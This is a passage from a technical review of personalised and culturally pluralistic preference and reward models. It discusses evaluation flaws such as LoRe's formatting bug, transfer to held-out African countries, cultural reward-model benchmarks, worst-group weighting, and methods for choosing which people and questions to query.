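Accuracy is also insensitive to differences between people. In an earlier example, everyone's weights had a shared part of length 1 and a personal part of length 0.5 at right angles to it. Suppose that the features vary equally in all directions and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. If the population direction predicts choices correctly 66.6 per cent of the time, knowing each person's weights exactly would raise accuracy to only about 69 per cent, because most of the predictions it reverses are for pairs between which the person is nearly indifferent. Real differences between people can therefore produce gains of a point or two, and a model that learns them imperfectly will gain less.

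Even so, the Community Alignment result suggests that the data contain few personal preferences this method can use. The method's measured contribution was zero, give or take about 0.2 points, even though many of the annotators provided hundreds of comparisons.

### LoRe's earlier accuracies

The evidence looked much more favourable in 2025, when Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0 per cent of PRISM choices correctly for both seen and unseen users. An ordinary model scored 64.0 per cent for seen users and 61.0 per cent for unseen ones. The unseen users had supplied fewer than four examples each on average, so LoRe appeared to adapt to new users from very little data without losing accuracy.

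Eldagla and colleagues found an error in LoRe's released code. It stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so rejected responses reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the chosen response from the punctuation alone, in the test data as well as in training. When they formatted both responses the same way, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, roughly the level of the existing reward model. They write that private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the error affected the published accuracies. Its exact effect is unclear, since the published figure was 71 per cent, not 98.

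Cai and colleagues' figures for LoRe on PRISM, 63.0 and 63.1 per cent, also show no benefit from personalisation. On the Reddit summaries, Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe beat the ordinary model by 6.2 points for new annotators, with 100 training comparisons per seen user. Cai and colleagues measured a lead of 0.8 points, mainly because their ordinary model was much better.

An error of this kind also removes the gap between seen and unseen users. The stray brackets were the same for everyone, so a model that relied on them would do equally well on users missing from its training data. Anything else that all users share has the same effect, including a legitimate preference for clear and accurate answers.

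### When people disagree strongly

Adaptation has worked best in simulations where users disagree strongly. Barreto and colleagues tested their reward-feature model on 500 held-out users from their simulation with 13 text properties, varying the probability that a user likes any given property. Users disagree most when this probability is 50 per cent and almost all agree when it is near 100 per cent.

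The ordinary model did well when users agreed and badly when they didn't. With at least 32 features, the adapted model's accuracy hardly changed, so its advantage grew with disagreement. The adapted model also improved with the number of training raters. With only ten examples from each new user, it predicted about 70 per cent of choices correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading language models of 2024, did no better than chance with the same ten examples in the prompt.

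Barreto and colleagues also had the ordinary and the adapted model each pick the best of up to 40 candidate responses. The simulated users preferred the adapted model's pick more often, and this preference grew with the number of candidates.

Bose and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated users whose scores were weighted averages of the scores from ten existing reward models. For the most diverse population, LoRe predicted 93.3 per cent of new users' choices correctly, compared with 86.4 per cent for the ordinary model. For the most uniform population, LoRe led by only 3.0 points. These users had exactly the structure that LoRe assumes, including weights that are never negative. The comparison is also valid only if the formatting error did not affect these runs.

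Barreto and colleagues came closer to real preferences by using existing reward models to simulate users. They had eight reward models for one dataset and ten for another. For each dataset, they trained on all but one of the reward models and adapted to the remaining one with 50 examples. The adapted model matched or clearly beat the ordinary one in most cases. Each of these reward models had learned from many people's choices, so the test resembles adapting to a new group more than to a new person.

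The researchers first kept only the comparisons that split the eight reward models five to three or four to four. A model that makes the same prediction for everybody can then be right at most 62.5 per cent of the time, averaged over the eight. The filter is reasonable for studying disagreement, but it makes the benefit of adaptation larger than it would be on an ordinary sample of comparisons, where the reward models mostly agree.

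These gains are compatible with the null results on real users. The simulated users disagreed about properties that a model can detect in the text, they always chose according to their preferences, and each training rater supplied thousands of comparisons by default. PRISM and Community Alignment have fewer comparisons per person and noisier choices, and their users may disagree less about the responses they compare. Barreto and colleagues expect adaptation to help even more with the individual people whose preferences the reward models average, because averaging reduces the differences between them. Testing this with the same filter would require many people to judge the same pair of responses, which PRISM's design mostly prevents.

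## Tests on non-Western and marginal populations

No one appears to have trained a few-shot, meta-learned preference model without one population, given it some of that population's answers, and measured how well it predicts the rest. This would be the most direct test, and existing data such as PRISM would allow it. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) points out that work on methods such as variational preference learning reports overall results for seen and unseen users, not results for each population. Zhao and colleagues plotted a learning curve for Nigeria, but it covers only one country from a hand-picked list.

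*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) applies a few-shot predictor to countries, but its results can't be used to judge the predictor's accuracy. The paper uses the predictions as rewards to train a language model, then scores the language model by how closely it matches those same predictions. A language model that reproduced the predictor's mistakes about a country would therefore get a perfect score. All the countries scored were also in training.

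The most relevant evidence comes from tests of language models that receive a population's name instead of its answers, and of reward models that don't adapt to anyone.

### Eight African countries left out of training

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, deliberately held out countries that would be hard to generalise to. They fine-tuned seven language models on the World Values Survey answers of 46 countries. One test set was all eight African countries in their data: Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Libya, Morocco, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zimbabwe. The other was eleven countries with medium GDP, spread over several continents. This second set is less distant than it sounds, since it includes New Zealand. It also shares Nigeria and Morocco with the first set.

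The prompt asks how someone from a given country would answer a question and lists the options with letters. The probabilities that the model gives to the letters form its predicted answer distribution. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the country's real one.

The model receives the new country's name but none of its answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about few-shot adaptation. They show how well knowledge from 46 countries transfers to a new one, but not how a model would perform if given 15 answers from that country.

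The table gives Jensen–Shannon similarities for Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. For the middle column, the researchers replaced the country in each prompt with one drawn at random from the survey.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, random country name | Fine-tuned, correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Medium-GDP countries, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
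| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

### How much of the gain belongs to the country

Fine-tuning raised similarity for the African countries from 0.650 to 0.881 on familiar questions, which looks like successful transfer to a missing region. But the model reached 0.826 even when the prompt named the wrong country. The share of the gain that doesn't depend on the correct name is

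$$\frac{0.826-0.650}{0.881-0.650}=0.76.$$

About three quarters of the improvement therefore comes from learning things that help with any country, such as how people usually answer these questions. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the share is 78 per cent. For the other six models, the share on this test ranges from 57 to 88 per cent.

These shares are approximate. A wrong name can mislead the model as well as deprive it of information, so a prompt with no name might have scored higher than 0.826. But a random draw sometimes picks a similar country, such as Kenya in place of Zimbabwe, which makes the wrong name less harmful. The correct name also helped before fine-tuning, when replacing it with a wrong one lowered similarity from 0.650 to 0.626. Fine-tuning raised the benefit of the correct name from 0.024 to 0.055, an increase that accounts for only 13 per cent of the total gain.

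Cao and colleagues read the swap more favourably, as evidence that fine-tuning makes models more sensitive to the country, and it does. Averaged over all seven models and five tests, swapping in a random country name lowers similarity by 0.026 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.005 before. The effect is about five times as large, but the name still accounts for little of the final similarity.

A simpler baseline predicts the average answer of the 46 training countries. The paper reports that this baseline reaches a similarity of only 0.509 on the African countries. That figure is hard to reconcile with the random-name result, because an average over many countries should usually be closer to a new country than a prediction made for one random country. The random-name result is probably the better guide to how well a model can do without knowing where its respondents live.

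*GeoReward* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that predicts preferences in different national markets from images and text. Hiding the country's name lowered the model's accuracy only from 60.4 to 57.3 per cent.

### New questions were harder than new countries

On questions missing from training, similarity for the African countries fell to 0.783. Similarity on the same questions was 0.777 for the 46 countries the model had trained on. The unfamiliar questions therefore caused the fall, and leaving a country out of training made no visible difference on new questions. In the rough comparison made earlier for SubPOP, new questions also seemed harder than new groups.

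Results on questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys also support this. The fine-tuned model scored 0.755 for the medium-GDP countries and 0.767 for ten of the training countries. On new World Values Survey questions, scores fell by a similar amount for the other Llama model and both Vicuna models, but the three distilled Qwen models scored about as well on new questions as on familiar ones for the African countries.

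The results for individual countries don't obviously follow distance from the training data. Cao and colleagues also measured how often the answer the model rated most probable was the country's most common one. On familiar questions, this accuracy was highest for Ethiopia and Nigeria, at close to 80 per cent, although the training data included no country south of the Sahara. On new questions it fell sharply, particularly for Egypt and Tunisia, even though the training countries included Jordan, Lebanon and Iraq, which share a language and much else with them. The new questions concerned political participation and political regimes, which may be harder to predict for countries that went through revolutions in 2011, but Cao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

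The African test was also easier in one respect, because neither its familiar nor its new questions included any of the survey's 35 on religious and ethical values. These are among the subjects on which populations differ most. The researchers used those 35 questions only to monitor training, and only for the 46 training countries.

With or without fine-tuning, the predictions varied less between countries than people's answers do. The learner with a narrow prior made the same error in the earlier example. This error barely lowers average similarity, because most countries are close to the average on most questions. It affects predictions for a country on the questions where its answers are unusual.

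### Reward models in other languages and countries

A growing number of benchmarks test reward models outside English. *CRISP* (2026), which trains a reward model for culturally appropriate behaviour, cites several studies as evidence that good general performance does not necessarily carry over to other languages or cultures.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed results in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 prompts in ten languages on cultural knowledge, values, safety and idioms. A reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. The table compares the best model overall, which is a language model prompted to act as a judge, with two conventional reward models that output a score.

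| Reward model | German | Thai | Vietnamese | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, as judge | 83.4% | 79.8% | 78.4% | 71.5% | 69.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 78.1% | 73.6% | 69.9% | 75.9% | 67.6% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 75.3% | 68.6% | 64.3% | 77.5% | 66.9% |

Arabic was the weakest language for eight of the ten best models. The best model did better in Thai and Vietnamese than in English, but the conventional reward models in the table did better in English than in either. Across all the models tested, scores were lower and less consistent in languages with fewer digital resources.

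Comparing scores across languages is risky because each language has its own prompts, and some sets may be harder than others. The benchmark also measures something narrower than preference. The researchers produced good responses by giving a strong language model an accurate reference text about the culture, and bad ones by giving it a mismatched text. Human annotators then checked a sample of 200 sets per culture. A high score therefore means that the reward model recognises documented facts and norms, but not necessarily that Arabic speakers, for example, would prefer the replies it scores highest in ordinary use.

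Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that weaker reward models rely on superficial cues. They altered the responses for 100 items each from the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish sets. In some versions they changed the central cultural content but kept the explicit label, such as the name of the culture. In others they kept the content but removed the label, changed the language or rephrased the sentences. The best models' scores moved most when the content changed, while the weaker models' scores moved more after superficial changes than after changes in content. A weaker model might therefore appear to perform well on a population by detecting only its name.

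Oh and colleagues report accuracy in predicting real choices by PRISM participants from seven countries. The first row below shows the accuracy of a general reward model from the OpenAssistant project. For the second row, they fine-tuned a separate copy of that model for each country on choices by other participants from that country.

| | South Africa | Israel | Canada | Australia | New Zealand | Chile | Mexico |
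|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 64.1% | 63.0% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 56.6% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the country | 61.8% | 66.0% | 63.6% | 59.9% | 62.6% | 60.0% | 60.9% |

The general model was hardly better than guessing for Mexico, and its second-worst result was for Chile. But it did best for South Africa, and it did worse for New Zealand than for Israel. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries from about 12 points to 6, mostly by raising the low scores.

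All these figures are based on small samples. PRISM's 33 country studies had about 27 participants each on average, and Oh and colleagues set aside 15 per cent of users for testing, which would be four people in an average country. The seven countries were among those with more participants, but differences between a few individuals could still explain much of the ranking. Participants also had to speak English, so the figure for Mexico is weak evidence about most Mexicans. There seem to be no comparable results by country for Community Alignment, which covers Brazil and India.

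### Predicting a country without any opinion data

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, train on no opinion data at all, so in that sense every population is missing. Their program receives a survey question and a country, and works in four steps:

1. It selects demographic traits. Age and gender are always included, and a language model adds education, religion or ethnicity if they seem relevant to the question.
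2. It combines the traits into groups, such as Muslim men aged 15 to 64, estimates each group's size from public statistics, and drops implausible combinations.
3. A language model writes a short biography of a typical member of each group, then several different views that such people might hold on the question.
4. A language model predicts an answer distribution from each view. The program averages these predictions within each group and then across groups.

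The researchers tested this on 2,088 GlobalOpinionQA questions, with real answers from 131 countries. The average Jensen–Shannon distance from those answers was between 0.27 and 0.29, depending on the language model, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 when the prompt named only the country. Writing several views per group contributed most to the result. On a subset of the data, using one view instead of several raised the distance from 0.21 to 0.31.

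Naming the country is a weak baseline, however, as one of the paper's examples shows. Asked whether protecting the environment should come before growth and jobs, Pakistanis split 30, 30, 23 and 16 per cent over four options. Prompting with the country's name put 52 per cent on the second option, at a distance of 0.169. Guessing equal shares for all four would have halved the distance, to about 0.086. The new method beat both here, predicting 28, 32, 23 and 17 per cent, at a distance of 0.019. But averaging many views tends to flatten predictions, and flat predictions do well on divided questions. A comparison with equal shares over all the questions would show how much of the average improvement reflects knowledge of the populations.

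Wu and colleagues also sorted countries into three tiers by income and development. The table gives average distances (lower is better) for one language model, Mistral-7B. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method, averages the predictions of several models, each trained on text from a different community.

| Questions and method | High tier | Medium tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, Modular Pluralism | 0.338 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
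| All questions, Demographic Pluralism | 0.285 | 0.284 | 0.298 |
| Health and environment, Modular Pluralism | 0.354 | 0.351 | 0.372 |
| Health and environment, Demographic Pluralism | 0.297 | 0.334 | 0.359 |

The new method improved predictions in every tier, but it helped rich countries most. On health and environment questions, it reduced the distance by 16 per cent in the high tier and by 3 per cent in the low tier. The gap between these tiers grew from 0.018 to 0.063, so the least-covered populations fell further behind the rest.

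The paper compares Demographic Pluralism with the fine-tuning method of Cao and colleagues, but the comparison doesn't settle which is better for a missing country. The test held out questions, not countries, so the fine-tuned models had trained on answers from the countries they were tested on. Demographic Pluralism had the smaller distance with three of four language models, and fine-tuning had a clearly smaller distance with the fourth (0.217 against 0.292).

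### Distant populations that models predict well

Some results suggest that models can be accurate even far from their training data. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked four language models to estimate what people in 125 countries believe about their compatriots, specifically what share would be willing to give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change. The best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by about 5 percentage points on average when given a set of statistics about each country.

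One of those statistics works somewhat like a context example, because it comes from the same survey. It is the share of people who say that they themselves would contribute. Adding it to the country's name had very different effects on the four models:

| Model | Error with name only | Error with name and own willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 points | 5.4 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 points | 5.4 points |
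| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 points | 13.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 points | 14.9 points |

The first two models used the extra answer well, but the other two relied on it too heavily and got worse. None had special training for the task, so this isn't evidence about meta-learned models, but it suggests that a genuine answer from a distant population helps only if the model gives it the right weight.

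Swapping the names of countries while keeping their statistics changed the errors by less than a point. A wrong name also had little effect in the experiments of Cao and colleagues, but there the reason was that most of what the model had learned applied everywhere. Here the models were given measurements of the country itself, so the name added little. An ordinary regression, fitted to some of the countries and tested on others, had an error of 4.8 points, close to Claude's 4.6. Beliefs about other people's willingness seem to depend on the population's own willingness in much the same way across the world, and shared regularities of this kind allow a model to make accurate predictions for a new group.

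The errors were still larger in poorer countries and those with less internet access. Depending on the model, income per head accounted for 11 to 27 per cent of the variation in error, and internet access for 8 to 24 per cent.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which compares 45 language models on 20 datasets, also found that models predict African survey answers relatively well. A score of 0 means that a prediction is no better than assigning every option an equal share, and 100 means that it is perfect. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41 overall. The leading models did best on datasets that included American opinion polls and Afrobarometer, a survey of 39 African countries, and much worse on moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. The type of question apparently mattered more than the continent. But the main test pools all of a survey's respondents, and predicting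 the average of 39 countries is easier than predicting how one country differs from the others.

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, 2025) compared answers from simulated respondents with a random-sample survey in Chile and found accuracy above 90 per cent on questions about trust, but uneven accuracy on other questions. High accuracy is easy to reach where people agree, because if 90 per cent of people give the same answer, a model that predicts that answer for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time.

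*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) found the more familiar pattern, in which language models match the United States better than other countries. It prompted eight models to answer as people from particular countries and compared the results with national scores on cultural dimensions such as long-term orientation. None of the models came close to China's scores, although two of them were developed there.

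### Minorities within a country

Models tend to predict the responses of groups within countries less accurately than those of whole populations. Hu and colleagues measured how much the SimBench scores of five leading models fell when the prompt specified a group instead of the general population. The average drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 4.8 for religious affiliation and 4.5 for income or social standing, but only 1.2 for gender. They had selected the questions on which groups differ most, so typical drops are probably smaller. They could not test predictions for combinations of groups, such as poor rural women, because too few respondents fit them.

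Wu and colleagues found a similar difference with respondent-level data from Pew and the World Values Survey. The average distance was 0.21 for countries and 0.27 for their demographic groups. Part of this difference must be noise, because the answer distribution of a group with few respondents is unreliable. They had data for 79 per cent of the groups, and the rest are in 17 countries without public records of individual answers.

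Models are almost impossible to test on small minorities with national survey data. In a national sample of 1,200 adults, a religious minority that makes up 2 per cent of the population has about 24 respondents. The standard error of a percentage near 50 is then about 10 percentage points, so the survey could hardly distinguish a model that is 15 points off from one that is exactly right.

The evidence is thinner still for Indigenous people. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) analyses how raters' backgrounds relate to their judgments of harm in PRISM. Its estimate of how the effect of being born in a more traditional country differs for Indigenous raters is 10, with an interval from −39 to +59. The corresponding interval for Black and African raters runs from −3 to +6, less than a tenth as wide. No study appears to have tested a few-shot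 preference model on an Indigenous population, or on data from the Arab Barometer, the main series of opinion surveys in the Arab world.

### Why a score can mislead across cultures

Most of these tests are in English, regardless of the language people answered in. Hu and colleagues use the official English version of every question to separate knowledge of a population from skill in its language. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a person who asks a chatbot for advice in Hausa needs it to have both.

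It isn't clear how much the language of the test matters. When Cao and colleagues repeated their experiment with the Chinese questionnaire, similarity for the African countries on familiar questions was 0.852 instead of 0.881. The drop is small, but Chinese is not a language of those countries either. Zhang and colleagues, whose Community Alignment study examined everyday chatbot replies, found that models leaned towards secular and self-expressive values in English, French, Italian and Portuguese, but that some shifted towards tradition and security in Hindi. An English-language test might therefore misjudge the replies that Hindi speakers receive.

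The same question can also mean different things in different populations. For instance, attendance at religious services is a poor measure of women's devotion where custom doesn't expect them to pray at a mosque. If a model has learned from its training groups that people who rarely attend services hold secular views, it would wrongly predict secular views for devout women in such a community, because their context examples would show low attendance.

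Populations also differ in how they use response scales. For example, one population might use the ends of a four-point scale freely and answer 30, 20, 20 and 30 per cent, while another with the same opinions avoids the ends and answers 10, 40, 40 and 10. A model that predicts the first pattern for the second population gets the opinions right but has a Wasserstein similarity of 0.87, lower than the 0.90 it would score by giving every option an equal share. Context examples have an advantage over a country's name here because they show how the group uses the scale.

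The data used to evaluate a model may not represent the population they are named after. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, judge language models against national scores from GLOBE, a study of cultural differences based on some 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. A model could match the Zimbabwean score and still be wrong about Zimbabwean farmers. Wu and Bodhwani also caution against treating a country or a language as a stand-in for a culture, since many communities are smaller than a country or extend across several.

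Even a sound survey measures only some kinds of preference. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a person came from, using only their answers to a large values survey. It was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Yet Zhang and colleagues, as noted earlier, found that people's choices between chatbot replies did not separate by values in this way. A model that fails to predict Egyptians' political opinions may therefore still predict which explanation of a tax form an Egyptian would prefer.

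Many people are missing from the tests for the same reasons that they are missing from the training data. Agarwal and colleagues planned their evaluation around India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but Prolific, the platform that also supplied PRISM's participants, had too few people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe for a human test. Random-sample surveys reach more people, but *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) gives the World Values Survey a low score for representing humanity because the countries it selects cover only a fraction of the world's population. Regional surveys such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro scored better when judged against the countries they are meant to cover. Predictions can't be checked for people no survey has interviewed, as in some war zones and remote language communities, and accuracy measured on their better-surveyed neighbours is a poor substitute.

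## Training and testing for wider coverage

Without collecting new data, a developer can give more weight in training to the groups that a model predicts worst. Developers hope that a model that predicts no training group badly will also work for more people who are missing from the training data.

### Weighting the hardest groups

Meta Reward Modeling includes such a step. In place of the plain sum of the users' losses $\mathcal L_i$ after adaptation, Cai and colleagues minimise

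$$\sum_i \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathcal L_i-\tau}{\gamma}\right)\mathcal L_i .$$

The threshold $\tau$ separates the harder half of the users in a batch from the easier half. With $\gamma=0.5$, the paper's setting, a user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. The batches in the main experiments held only two users, so the "hard" user was the one with the higher loss.

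This weighting raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users from 37.2 to 37.9 per cent, but each figure varied by almost a percentage point between random splits. Accuracy for all new users rose from 64.5 to 64.9 per cent, so only about 0.3 points of the 0.7-point gain were specific to the worst-served. When Cai and colleagues concentrated the weighting on the hardest tenth of each batch instead of the hardest half, accuracy was lower both overall and for the worst-served users.

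One reason may be that even a good prediction can have a high loss. If a group splits 55 to 45 on every question, a perfect model has an average log loss of 0.69. If another group splits 90 to 10 and the model predicts 57 to 43, its loss is only 0.59. Training that gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss will keep favoring the first group, even though only the predictions for the second can improve.

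Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, go further and minimise the largest loss of any training group. If $F_i(w)$ is the loss for group $i$ after adaptation from the starting point $w$, then

$$\min_w\max_i F_i(w)=\min_w\max_{p}\sum_i p_i F_i(w),$$

where $p$ ranges over all ways of dividing a total weight of 1 among the groups. The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it reaches that term when all the weight is on the worst group. If no training group has a loss above 0.30, no mixture of those groups does either. This is useful when a group makes up 1 per cent of the training data and 60 per cent of the eventual users.

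Low error on every training group doesn't guarantee low error on a population that isn't a mixture of those groups. Suppose 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another say yes to a question, and a model predicts 75 per cent for everyone. The prediction is at most 15 points off for any mixture of the two groups, but 45 points off for a population in which 30 per cent say yes.

A population can also lie outside the mixtures of the training groups when each of its answers is within the range found among those groups. Suppose 90 per cent of one group agree with each of two statements, and 10 per cent of another group agree with each. In any mixture of the two groups, both statements have the same rate of agreement, so a population that agrees 90 per cent with the first and 10 per cent with the second is not a mixture of them. The mixtures of 14 groups span at most 13 dimensions, while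 the answers to 100 yes/no questions can vary in 100.

The guarantee is narrower still when a model adapts to new data. The theorem of Collins and colleagues assumes that each new dataset comes entirely from one of the training groups. If each citizen of a country resembles one training group or another, the theorem applies when the model adapts to each citizen separately, but not when it adapts to their pooled answers.

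The method can still help outside its guarantee. Collins and colleagues trained image classifiers on 25 alphabets and tested them on 20 new ones. With 20 characters to tell apart and five examples of each, the robust method raised average accuracy on the new alphabets from 80.0 to 87.6 per cent and accuracy on the worst alphabet from 67.9 to 78.2 per cent. Picking alphabets equally often, as the robust method did, might have achieved much of this improvement on its own. The ordinary method picked alphabets in proportion to how many different 20-character problems they allow, so an alphabet of 40 characters was about 2.6 million times as likely to be picked as one of 25.

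Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the worst-group objective to a language model that receives the group's name in its prompt. The groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and all five were in the training data. The method improved results for the worst-predicted country and narrowed the gap between countries. They say it has no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. Srewa and colleagues weight every group by its past results instead of focusing only on the worst one, and report results up to 28 per cent better for the worst group than with plain averaging. However, those results don't measure agreement with the groups' real answers.

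### Choosing whom to ask

To cover preferences that are not mixtures of the existing groups' preferences, a developer needs data from other people. The bound of Barreto and colleagues favours many raters over many answers from each, but extra raters widen coverage only if they differ from those already in the data. In the earlier example, only one training group in a hundred cared about the second feature, say warmth, and the diversity measure $\nu$ was 0.01. Adding ten groups of the common kind lowers $\nu$ slightly, to 0.009, while adding ten of the rare kind raises it to 0.10, so that errors in the learned features count a tenth as much in the bound. However, to recruit ten groups of the rare kind, a developer must already suspect that some people care about warmth.

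A program can also decide whose labels to buy. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start with a language model's guesses about how each person would choose and replace a fifth of the guesses with real labels. The value of asking person $i$ about comparison $j$ is roughly

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\,w_i\,(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1},\qquad s_{ij}=\mu(1-p)^2+(1-\mu)p^2 .$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the person prefers the first response, $\mu$ is the average estimate from three other language models, and $s_{ij}$ is the resulting estimate of the error. $M$ is the number of comparisons per person, $w_i$ is a priority that the developer sets, and $U_i$ measures how accurate the person's labels already are. With $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, a person with $U_i=0.77$ counts 1.6 times as much as one with $U_i=0.87$.

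Giving some people priority can make the labels worse for others. When Ding and colleagues doubled the priority of a chosen tenth of people and gave no extra weight to those with poor labels, more than a third of the budget went to that tenth. Their labels improved by 9 to 10 points, but the average over everyone fell.

The researchers then trained a model on the mixed labels. It achieved 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement that real labels for every comparison would have brought, both for people in training and for held-out ones. At this stage, which comparisons had real labels mattered more than whose they were. On the two collections where the researchers tried four settings, changing the priorities moved no measure for the people in training by more than 0.13 points, while choosing comparisons by this method instead of at random gained at least 0.37.

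All the people in the training experiments were fictional characters with synthetic preferences, so the collection named after Africa contains no choices by Africans. The error estimate relies on disagreement between language models, so it can miss errors they share about a missing population. If all four models give a response a 90 per cent chance and only 10 per cent of a community would choose it, the estimated error is 0.09 and the true error is 0.73. If one model gives 90 per cent and the others average 50 per cent, the estimated error is 0.41, so the program spends its budget on that comparison instead.

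*Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which members of a new group to question. The method clusters members with similar attributes and answers, questions the people at the centre of each cluster, and predicts everyone else's answers. On CES, an American election survey, it predicted answers more than 12 per cent better in relative terms when it could question a tenth of the members in each round. Before any answers arrive, the method can sort people only by attributes from its training data, such as age bands. If a community is divided mainly by caste or clan, it may question people from one side and attribute their answers to the other.

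### Choosing what to ask

Well-chosen questions make a small number of context examples go further. Shenfeld and colleagues pick the pair of responses that maximises

$$\Delta\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\Delta\phi,$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the responses' features and $H$ adds up the information from earlier answers. Suppose the answers so far contain five units of information about a user's weight on length and one about the weight on warmth. A pair that differs by 1 in length then scores 0.2 and a pair that differs by 1 in warmth scores 1, so the next question is about warmth. In their experiments, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

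Another test applied the method to 28 volunteers, using features learned from simulated users. After making 15 comparisons each, the volunteers preferred the personalised replies to GPT-4o's default replies 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval: 57 to 77). Features learned from simulated users can therefore be useful for real people. But the test didn't include replies adjusted to suit the average user, so some of the gain may come from changes that everyone would like.

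*VISTA* (2026) selects survey questions by how much information they are expected to provide about the answers it has to predict. It stops when the largest expected gain from any remaining question falls below a set fraction of its initial value. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) asks five questions and infers the other preferences from correlations in the training population.

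These methods all calculate a question's value from patterns learned in training, so they can overlook questions that would reveal differences outside those patterns. Two replies that differ only in a respectful title have $\Delta\phi=0$ if no feature measures titles, so the pair scores zero and the program never shows it to anyone. If every training group says yes to a question 80 per cent of the time, the question can't help tell those groups apart, but it may be the best one for recognising a population unlike any of them. A stopping rule can make this worse, since the program may stop asking as soon as it has identified the training group that fits best.

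A developer can counter this by reserving a few context questions on which the familiar groups agree. If five members are chosen at random, the chance that at least four say no is 0.7 per cent in a group where 80 per cent say yes, and 74 per cent in a population where 20 per cent say yes.

### When the answers fit no learned pattern

If the context examples look unlike anything in training, a developer can fall back on the population direction or decline to predict. The probabilities that a Bayesian program assigns to the known kinds of group can't reveal that a group is unfamiliar, because they always add up to 1. For example, the earlier program that knew only 90 and 60 per cent groups was almost certain that the 30 per cent group was a 60 per cent group.

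A check of absolute fit instead estimates how often the best-matching known group would produce such answers. The table shows how this check performs if it flags a group that gives unusually few yes answers.

| Answers | Flag at or below | False alarms, 60 per cent group | Detection, 50 per cent group | Detection, 30 per cent group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 yeses | 1% | 5% | 38% |
| 20 | 7 yeses | 2% | 13% | 77% |
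| 40 | 17 yeses | 2% | 21% | 97% |

With 20 answers, the check usually detects a large mismatch but not a small one. It can't detect a population that answers the context questions like a familiar group and differs only on other questions.

With pairwise choices, the check misses a group that cares only about something no feature measures. The fitted weights end up near zero, and the model predicts about 50 per cent for every pair. Those predictions fit the group's choices as well as they would fit random ones. To distinguish an unmeasured preference from random choice, a developer can show one pair to several members of the group. If none of ten members had a preference, nine or more would choose the same response only 2 per cent of the time.

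Measuring how far a user lies from the learned patterns is also an unreliable check. During training, the variational model of Lee and colleagues penalises user distributions that are far from its shared references, so the encoder learns to place users near them. It may do the same with someone who doesn't belong there.

Falling back on the population direction is a good response to noisy context examples. The population direction predicted the preferences of Eldagla and colleagues' held-out annotators at least as well as the adapted weights did. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models chose the right response 70 to 75 per cent of the time without any user profile. Many personal requirements, such as a clear structure, overlap with general ones.

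When the mismatch is real, falling back to the average prediction can increase the error. The average for the two known kinds of group is 75 per cent, so the error for the 30 per cent group rises from 30 points to 45, because falling back undoes an adaptation that had moved the prediction in the right direction. It would be better to use the group's own frequency instead of the learned prior for this type of question, or to decline to predict until more answers arrive.

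### Learning shared features without identities

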